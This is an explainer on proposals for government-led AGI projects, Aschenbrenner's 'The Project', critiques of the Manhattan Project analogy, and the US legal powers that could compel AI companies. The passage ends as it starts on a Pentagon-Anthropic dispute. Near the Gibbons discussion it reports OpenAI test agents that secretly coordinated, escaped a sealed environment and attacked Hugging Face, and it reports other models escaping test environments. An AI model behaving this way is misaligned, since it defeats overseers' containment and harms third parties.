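# Government-Led AGI Projects: The Proposals, Their Use of Agreement and Force, and the Risk of Concentrated Power

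## What a government-led AGI project would be

A government-led AGI project is one organisation, run or backed by a government or a group of governments, that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in place of the companies now competing to do so. The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the international body that ran early communications satellites. The proposals differ on who would belong and what would happen to everyone outside. As of December 2026, no government has publicly set up such a project.

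AGI means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary in how much they require. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines it as AI that is about as capable as people across the vast majority of intellectual tasks, such as a drop-in replacement for any remote worker. Hastings-Woodhouse defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. This definition is much stricter, because it excludes an AI that is worse than people in even one area.

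Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In official American documents from late 2026, however, "super intelligence" may just mean AI. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order making it the official replacement for the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### Compute and weights

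A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. To train one, a company runs a program on thousands of chips. The program repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The chips supply compute, the computing power needed to train or run AI. A government that wanted to control frontier AI would want to hold both the compute and the weights, for different reasons.

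Frontier training takes many thousands of expensive, advanced chips housed in large data centres, so a big effort is hard to hide. Barnett and Scher think that rival states can probably see a good deal of one another's AI work for this reason, but warn that this visibility may not last. Whoever controls the chips also controls who else can train frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government could gain this control without any company changing owners, by directing so much of the available compute to its own project that nobody outside it could do a frontier training run. Whether US law would allow this is disputed.

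Rules about compute usually measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The total over a training run measures the run's size. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to tell the government about models they planned to train with more than 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold allows more capable models over time, because algorithms improve. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for these improvements, so it tracks capability more closely than the raw count. If a new method reaches the same performance with a quarter of the operations, a run of 10^26 FLOP does what once took 4 × 10^26, so its effective compute is 4 × 10^26. Company safety frameworks already used effective compute in 2025. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI set the point for retesting its models at every doubling of effective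 compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

Weights are data, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training and needs only enough chips to run the model, while the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without government help it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. This is one of the main arguments for government involvement.

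A government that held the chips and the model weights would still need what Barnett and Scher call algorithmic secrets, the techniques and insights that make models much more capable. Much of this knowledge is in researchers' heads, so even a government that seized every data centre would need the staff to keep working.

### Frontier AI in December 2026

Private companies build the leading models. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their systems increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Autonomous agents drove several high-profile hacking incidents earlier in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The strongest models are not on sale. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that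 many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack needs too much computing power to be practical.

For governments, the most important question is how soon AI will do AI research itself. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express, scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year had brought roughly two years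 of progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI's help with the research. Employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had said of an earlier model a few months before. That estimate is rough because it comes from informal polls and interviews. Humans still ran the research, with AI mostly assisting, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

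Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions, saying that publishing the details could hand competitors a roadmap. He also read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

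Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its AI forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and calculated that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

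Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at under 4%. They could not determine why the model missed this. Its underestimate is a fair reason to expect faster progress, but also a reason not to rely on any particular month.

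Others who follow the field are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. So the disagreement is partly about whether progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messy ones, and may also be partly about whether Anthropic is typical.

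If AI takes over the research that improves AI, each better model would help make the next, and progress could become very fast. This is called an intelligence explosion. It matters to the case for a government project because a lead of a few months might then grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Barnett and Scher describe a possible US project that aims to gain that kind of advantage over China. An intelligence explosion also matters to the case against such a project, because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, for systems smarter than people. Lifland and colleagues think that the companies are not on track to solve it in time, and that China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the weights.

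### How far a government could go

The US government has so far kept its distance. On 29 September 2026 the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported the vice president's stated preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Barnett and Scher doubt that so light a touch can last once AI matters more to armies and economies. The steps open to a government, roughly from least involvement to most, are:

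1. Regulation: companies build, and the law sets conditions, such as the mandatory risk assessments and the power to block training that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in November 2026.
2. Defence contracts: the state buys models or services, and has a big customer's influence over them.
3. Equity stakes: the state owns shares, which Trump said in June 2026 might happen with OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, as reported in Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).
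4. A joint venture: companies and the state put staff, chips and money into a new body and share control of it.
5. Full nationalisation: the government takes ownership of a company or its assets.
6. A project of several states: a group of governments pays for the work and runs it under an agreement.
7. A worldwide monopoly: one project builds frontier AI for the whole world, and nobody else may.

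The order isn't strict. A government can own shares in a company without controlling it, and it could nationalise three companies and leave them competing with one another. A centralised project is one organisation, run or backed by one or more governments, that does all or nearly all frontier development within a country or alliance, or worldwide. Hastings-Woodhouse puts it at the extreme end of what the US government might do, and takes no position on whether it would be wise.

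Some of the public argument is about ownership. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a country cannot leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), arguing that every big change in communications technology has eventually brought calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether AI is different, as people who expect an intelligence explosion think it is.

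### The proposals, and what to ask of them

The main proposals, by date:

- Since at least 2017: CERN for AI, a name that different authors have given to quite different plans for a shared laboratory.
- October 2023: MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would hold a worldwide monopoly.
- June 2024: The Project, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of a US national effort.
- July 2024: Chips for Peace, Cullen O'Keefe's plan for the United States and its allies to use their hold on the chip supply.
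- 2025: Intelsat for AGI, a plan for a US-led project of allied states from the research organisation Forethought.

Chips for Peace is a coordination scheme, not an AGI project. It would leave AGI development to private companies rather than create a new developer. It belongs with the other proposals because it tries to get states to accept common rules through compute alone, so comparing it with them helps show how much a single project would add.

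Four questions apply to each of them.

Who builds? It could be the present companies, a merger of them, or a new laboratory that has to hire their staff away.

Somebody in a government-led AGI project has to choose what to train, when to stop and who may use the result. The worry is power concentration, in which control over the economy, the state or the military shifts to very few people. This could happen, for example, through a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. Such a loyalty might never be apparent from the project's formal chain of command.

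Some plans include exclusivity, a rule that nobody outside the project may train models above a set size or capability. Without such a rule, the project is one more competitor, although a well-funded one.

Enforcement within one country may rely on law or on control of the chips. Enforcement between countries also requires verification, the methods by which states check that others are keeping an agreement. Barnett and Scher list international inspections, satellite imagery and mechanisms built into chips. States then have to respond to any violation they find, and the proposed responses range from withholding chips to threatening force.

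## Aschenbrenner's "The Project": a US national effort

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of a national project. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than its human supervisors. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. In one chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will end up in charge of building superintelligence. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and Aschenbrenner took the idea mainstream. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (June 2024) cautioned that he had founded an AGI investment firm, so he was not disinterested. It added that most experts did not share his belief that language models would develop into AGI.

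### The forecast

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting that the government will step in, not arguing that it should. But he also recommends it, calling The Project the only sane option and arguing that if it is coming anyway, it should come early. The two claims need separate tests, since a government might well step in even if it shouldn't.

His model for how it would start is the spring of 2020. In early March officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects the response to AI to be just as late and clumsy, and just as large. His dates are:

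- 2025–26: AI outperforms people with PhDs at raw problem-solving.
- 2026–27: the mood in Washington darkens, and officials start asking whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project.
- Late 2026 to 2028: The Project begins.
- 2028–29: an intelligence explosion is under way, with superintelligence by 2030.

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the Project results from scientists, executives and officials gradually coming to agree that AGI is close, rather than from any single event. A frightening demonstration speeds up this agreement, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the American AI companies might do the same.

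Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the military to employ the researchers, though he doesn't rule it out. The companies might work with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or they might enter a joint venture with the big cloud providers and the government. The companies would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. In a footnote, he points out that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. In another, he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

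### Five reasons for government control

Aschenbrenner starts with AGI's military importance. He thinks the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, so the country would have to replace its forces rather than modernise them. The most urgent work would be defending against superhuman hackers, engineered pathogens, and drone swarms that could destroy the American nuclear deterrent in a first strike. That would make AGI a defence programme even if companies nominally owned it. Civilian uses would follow in private hands. He gives the example of Boeing, which built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

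Aschenbrenner also argues that something this powerful should be under the government's chain of command, subject to the courts and constitutional checks, rather than under a chief executive or a nonprofit's board.

He thinks no private company could withstand Chinese espionage at full strength. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. They would work in a SCIF, a type of facility the US government uses to handle secret intelligence. He considers security almost a sufficient reason by itself for a government project.

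His safety argument is mostly about speed. Competing companies might race through an intelligence explosion even if each would prefer to use some of its lead to solve safety problems. He imagines a team whose alignment measurements have become ambiguous. It is considering delaying the next training run by three months when it receives intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Regulators who spend years developing standards could not make such a decision. He admits he isn't confident that a government project could make it competently either.

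The last reason is the international situation. A national project could pool Western scientists and chips, defend data centres against sabotage, and stay ahead of authoritarian states. It could also enforce a nonproliferation regime and shut down dangerous superintelligence projects elsewhere.

These reasons call for different amounts of government involvement. AI's military importance makes the state a customer for it. Security requires vetting, guards and help from the intelligence agencies, which the state could provide to three companies as well as to one. Safety is the strongest reason for a merger, because rivals find it hard to slow down together. But a government with the power to block training runs could make them all pause without merging them. Aschenbrenner objects that regulation would be too slow for a situation that changes every week. The case for merging therefore depends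 heavily on how sudden the intelligence explosion would be.

### Allies and everyone else

Aschenbrenner wants two tiers of international partners. He models the inner tier on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their nuclear work and not to use the resulting weapons against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The inner tier's members would be Britain (for Google DeepMind), Japan and South Korea (for the chip supply chain), and NATO countries and other core democracies (for their industry). They would develop superintelligence together and, he hopes, act as a check on how any one of them used it.

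The outer tier, which could include non-democracies, would get a deal like Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. The United States and its partners would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against members. In return, members would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments, and accept limits on uses with military potential.

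The wartime precedent suggests that members of the inner tier would not be equal partners. In *The Manhattan Project* (2010), F. G. Gosling, then chief historian at the US Department of Energy, writes that the British had made important theoretical contributions but lacked the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival. They reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site.

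### The Manhattan Project as precedent

Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project mainly to show that a government can ignore a technology for years and then commit to it completely, and the history supports him. Albert Einstein's letter warning Roosevelt about the bomb dates from August 1939, and the president's Advisory Committee on Uranium first met that October. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences in 1941 gave Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, no evidence that a bomb would arrive in time to matter. Then in July 1941 a British group, the MAUD Committee, reported that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, and that a bomb existing aircraft could carry might be ready in about two years.

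Aschenbrenner says that the American committee ignored the British findings for months, but Gosling says that Bush and his deputy got to work as soon as they saw the draft, and that Bush briefed Roosevelt in October. In both accounts, approval was slow. Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb in December 1942, 40 months after Einstein's letter, which was longer than the 31 months from approval to the first test.

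The Manhattan Project was expensive, but less so than people tend to assume. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts its cost at $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million. That is around $37 billion in today's money, according to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* In its peak year, the project took 0.4% of GDP. The B-29 bomber cost more, about $3 billion according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, which supports Aschenbrenner's remark that Boeing and the military carried out the most expensive weapons programme of the war. The trillions he expects from Congress would be a far larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project took, closer to that of the Covid response.

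Officials kept the project secret from Congress as well as from Germany. Bush worried that any appropriations committee would dismiss the bomb as science fiction, according to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011). At first officials diverted money that Congress had approved for other purposes. In 1944 they needed $800 million more, and congressional leaders hid it in a military spending bill under the words "expediting production". The reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, found that only seven or eight members of Congress knew. When Senator Harry Truman grew suspicious of the spending, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to trust the department and didn't explain until Truman was president.

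Aschenbrenner wants to avoid a repeat of this, which is why he includes a footnote about Senate confirmation. He adds that even the vice president didn't know about the bomb. That is true of Truman, who became vice president in January 1945, but not of Henry Wallace. Gosling records that Wallace received a briefing in July 1941 and then sat on the small group that set atomic policy.

Another part of the history fits the essay less well. The Americans believed they were racing Hitler to a bomb, but Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to one at the end of the war than at the beginning. A government can therefore start a crash programme because it wrongly believes that a rival is racing it.

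### Critics of the nuclear analogy

In September 2026, Rebecca Gibbons criticised the comparison with the Manhattan Project in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks. Her article discusses command, safety and the framing itself.

Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy half right about command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while chief executives answer to investors. Although these checks seem to support Aschenbrenner, the chain of command he describes as proven is itself in dispute. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and that members of Congress have tried to limit it. Gibbons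 recommends oversight and regulation of every developer.

The Pentagon uses the term surety for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Gibbons argues that surety looks much harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear weapons. AI companies make money by distributing their product as widely and quickly as they can. Their control over models is also weak before release, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in what should have been a sealed environment. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised themselves into teams. They then broke out to the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task.

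The incident offers evidence both for and against The Project. A government site with no outside connection might have contained the agents. But OpenAI also thought its test environment was sealed, and guards and vetting protect more against thieves and spies than against the system being tested.

Gibbons recalls that Einstein, late in life, said his biggest regret was signing the 1939 letter that helped lead to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons wants policy to give the government time to deal with AI's many possible threats, and a race would make that hard.

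Others object that the two technologies have different owners. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues that the US government began and ran the bomb project, whereas private companies started, funded and carried out the work on AI. The historian Adam Tooze similarly argues in an October 2026 column that the main actors today are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest, not scientists, soldiers or officials. He adds that the Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, which the Trump administration and Elon Musk strongly oppose. Aschenbrenner partly anticipates the objection about ownership when he calls his scheme unusually private. But the objection also weakens his forecast, because a president who wanted The Project would have to deal with companies that have shareholders, customers and lobbyists, while Roosevelt didn't have to take the bomb away from anyone.

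Nuclear weapons are also easier to control physically than AI. A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, and states could control both, as the blogger Philipp Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026). Anyone can copy stolen model weights, and methods spread through published papers. This is a bigger problem for the nonproliferation deal in Aschenbrenner's outer tier than for the national project, although controlling chips might partly make up for it.

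The comparison can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, and finds that such analogies can inform policy even where the technologies differ substantially. The Congressional Research Service, writing about energy research, identified conditions that helped the Manhattan Project succeed: a threat that policymakers felt, a single clear goal, and a government that was itself the customer. AI arguably meets the first condition, but it lacks a comparably agreed goal because people define AGI differently, and most of its customers are private.

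### The forecasts in December 2026

Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most had come true or were on course. The best model Aschenbrenner cited scored 60% on a graduate-level science benchmark, and he predicted that models would master it within one or two generations. By May 2026 one model scored 94.3%. He also expected large gains from letting models think for longer, and OpenAI released a model built to do this about three months after the essay appeared. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in November also fits his schedule.

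US officials began comparing AI to the Manhattan Project earlier than Aschenbrenner's timeline suggested. Gibbons quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, describing the AI race in February 2025 as "Manhattan Project 2". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a social media post in which the Energy Department called AI "the next Manhattan Project". Trump's November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission also used Manhattan Project language. That programme uses the national laboratories to speed up science with AI, but it doesn't merge the companies or put the government in charge of building AGI.

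There have also been alarming demonstrations, though not quite of the kind he described. A Foreign Affairs essay, available in Russian from Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, describes concern in Washington after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that models had escaped test environments and reached the internet. It argues that these incidents are too remote from most people's lives and have done too little damage so far to create lasting political pressure. If that's right, the trigger may need to be considerably worse than anything seen so far.

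The institutions haven't appeared. In May, Dubach found no merger of the companies, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. The government had loosened controls on chip exports rather than tightening them, and had approved large sales to the Gulf on commercial terms. As of December 2026, the leading companies are still separate and competing, and no government has announced a merged project.

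The Manhattan Project was kept secret, and a small AGI project could be too. But The Project as Aschenbrenner describes it would be very hard to hide, because it would absorb the leading companies and cost trillions of dollars.

How badly this counts against him depends on what he predicted. Dubach treats the forecast as full nationalisation, which is stricter than the text, and still gives partial credit for the growth in defence contracting. Dubach also regards Stargate, a four-year, $500 billion investment plan from OpenAI and its partners, as in effect a public-private partnership for national security. That would be $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of a US economy of about $30 trillion, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. So investors have announced spending on that scale without a government project. If "The Project" only means that the national security agencies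 become heavily involved, the forecast is already coming true, but we can infer little from it about who will be in charge. The predictions worth testing are the merger, the secure site and the money from Congress. None has come true, though his forecast runs to 2028.

Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner forecasts well where trends are regular, as with computing and energy, and badly where elections and coalitions decide the result. This seems plausible, but most of the political forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived yet.

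### Is centralisation inevitable?

In an appendix to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson examine the stronger claim that Western AGI development must end up in one project. They published it as a rough research note and say they are not very close to the US government. They consider centralisation plausible but not inevitable, and reply to three arguments that it is inevitable.

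One is economies of scale, since training might become so expensive that only one developer can afford it. They answer that the number of viable projects depends on revenue relative to cost. Suppose that staying at the frontier costs $200 billion a year and the whole market yields $500 billion. A single project would make $300 billion. Two projects that split the market evenly would take in $250 billion each and make $50 billion each. Three would take in about $167 billion each and lose $33 billion each. In general, the market supports at least two projects whenever total revenue is more than double the cost of one. Rising costs therefore don't necessarily leave room for only one developer. If cost and revenue both grew tenfold, the market would still support two.

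The example makes two assumptions that favor competition. The first is that the projects split the market evenly. If the leader took 70%, the second project would receive $150 billion and lose money. The second is that rivals don't push prices down. If competition cut total revenue to $380 billion, two equal projects would each take in $190 billion and also lose money. However, Hadshar and Davidson point out that competition can produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated cost, and that antitrust law works against monopolies. In a footnote about open-source AI, Aschenbrenner himself predicts two or three leading players, even with computing clusters that cost hundreds of billions. If scale did leave only one company, the result would be a private monopoly rather than a government project.

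The argument from decisive strategic advantage is more serious. The first company to automate AI research might gain such an advantage, which would centralise power regardless of what the market supports. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned about this but think governments could prevent it. They suggest outside oversight of how the leading company trains and uses its models. They also suggest requiring it to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rival developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

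Aschenbrenner estimates that compute and algorithms together increase effective compute about tenfold each year, so a tenfold gap equals roughly a year of normal progress. In an intelligence explosion, the leader might make that much progress far faster. The rule would still keep rivals within a factor of ten, but nobody knows whether a tenfold advantage would be decisive at that level. Selling weights also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's security argument, since every buyer is another place to steal them from. Hadshar and Davidson believe such measures could make the risk very low "if implemented well". A decisive advantage therefore isn't inevitable, but it is unclear how likely governments are to act in time.

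The third argument, which is the closest to Aschenbrenner's own, is that AGI will matter so much to national security that the government is bound to centralise it. Hadshar and Davidson accept that the government will very likely want heavy involvement, but reply that it can get this through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin supports their reply, because these are separate companies that compete for the Pentagon's business.

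Events in 2026 point the same way. In January the US defence secretary ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. In the memorandum, which Jackie Singh quotes in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026), the secretary asked for systems whose components the military can replace "at commercial velocity". That is easier with several suppliers than with one. The Pentagon also quarrelled with Anthropic over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Gibbons reports that the company lost its contract. A government with only one AGI developer couldn't drop its supplier like that. The quarrel might also convince some officials that they need more control over the companies. But so far the US government has made more demands of AI companies as a customer and has not taken over development itself.

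Whether a national project is inevitable is disputed, and the answer affects what people should do now. Aschenbrenner argues that an early start would leave time to secure the weights, brief officials and build a working merged organisation before the crisis. Hadshar and Davidson agree that if a project is coming anyway, it is better to work on a good version early. If one isn't, campaigning for an early start could create a project that would otherwise never have existed.

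## What the US government has done and could compel

Aschenbrenner expects the AI companies to merge under government pressure. The government's power to apply that pressure lawfully depends on a few statutes and two constitutional limits. Congress wrote most of the statutes with factories in mind. The constitutional limits are that a president needs legal authority to take private property and that the government has to pay for what it takes.

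### The Defense Production Act

The president's main power to give orders to private companies comes from the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War, and presidents of both parties have since used it for purposes as varied as vaccines and clean energy. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that it has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. President Biden's rule that companies report large training runs relied on Title VII of the Act, which lets the government collect information. Title I is much stronger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains what it lets a president do:

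- Priority: a company must fill the government's orders before anyone else's. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. For AI, it means getting the same model as other customers, but first.
- Compelled contracts: a company must accept work that it would rather refuse.
- Allocation: the president can direct materials, services and facilities to particular uses, and attach conditions. In the Korean War the government rationed copper and aluminium this way, but it has barely used the power since.

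The main legal uncertainty is whether the government can demand something a company doesn't already make. Some agencies have said it can, but the Act doesn't clearly grant this power, and by default the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply. Courts are also sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording.

The government's legal position gets weaker as it asks for more. It could almost certainly demand priority access to an existing model. If it wanted the same model without the contract terms that restrict its use, it could argue that the product is unchanged, and the company could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation favours the government here. Forcing a company to retrain its model would be hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The company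 might also argue that training decisions are speech protected by the First Amendment. Disobeying a valid order would risk criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and go to court immediately.

A merged national project would need researchers as well as models. Title I expressly excludes employment contracts, so a president couldn't use it to make researchers stay in their jobs, let alone move to a secure site. That is a serious gap if much of the important knowledge is in their heads.

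Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, these provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress set the next expiry for September 2026. A project lasting several years would depend on repeated renewals. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but restrict Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The restriction may matter less than it appears, since a president can declare a national emergency himself.

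### Closing off compute without taking a company

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government could stop outside training runs by directing compute elsewhere. This would depend mostly on the allocation power. Suppose the United States has ten data centres big enough for a frontier training run. The president orders the owners of nine to work for the government's project, and lets the tenth run existing models but not train new ones. This would give the government's project exclusivity without nationalising any company, because the outside companies would keep their shares, staff, weights and customers but have nowhere in the country to train a successor to their current models.

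To control the general distribution of a material under Title I, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government couldn't otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. A shortage of advanced chips would make these findings easier to justify. A court might still object if the real purpose were to stop rivals from training rather than to supply the project. The power also wouldn't cover foreign companies' data centres abroad.

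Allocation might also be much cheaper than seizure. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more important work. It never took possession of the mines, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that it owed the owners nothing. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), by contrast, the government had taken control of a coal mine to prevent a strike and had to cover losses. An order to keep a data centre idle would resemble the gold mine case, while an order putting government staff in charge of it would resemble the coal mine case. An order to do the government's training there would fall between the two, though the government would normally pay for the service.

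### Seizure and compensation

In April 1952, with the Korean War under way and a strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. It held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

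In 1952 the Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Truman hadn't used its procedures. Congress let that power expire the following year, so the Act would give a president who wanted to seize an AI company today less help than it offered Truman. An older power, still in force under the Military Selective Service Act, lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders for goods. It is doubtful whether model weights or cloud services would count as goods.

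*Youngstown* doesn't stop Congress from nationalising the companies by law. The main obstacle would be the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. Investors valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion in October 2025, more than 16 times the roughly $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for all Defense Production Act funding in its 2027 budget.

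### Shares and voluntary agreements

The government can gain influence more cheaply by buying part of a company. In August 2025 it agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for a stake of roughly 10%, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A stake like this gives the public a share of the profits but little say over what the company builds. In June 2026 Trump suggested that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On similar terms, this would centralise very little, because the three companies would remain rivals with the same minority shareholder. The House bill would limit equity investments under the Defense Production Act.

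The Act's Section 708 is less well known and may be more useful for a joint project. It protects competitors from antitrust liability when they cooperate under an agreement that the president has initiated for national defence. The attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary and that nothing less restrictive would work. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that the second Trump administration has authorised its use twice, for munitions and for nuclear energy. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that Section 708 doesn't expire with the rest of the Act. AI companies might be able to use it to share security measures or coordinate a pause, but they would have to be willing, and no published court decision clarifies how far the protection goes.

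### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came closest to using these powers against an AI developer in February 2026. Unless another source is named, the facts below are from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

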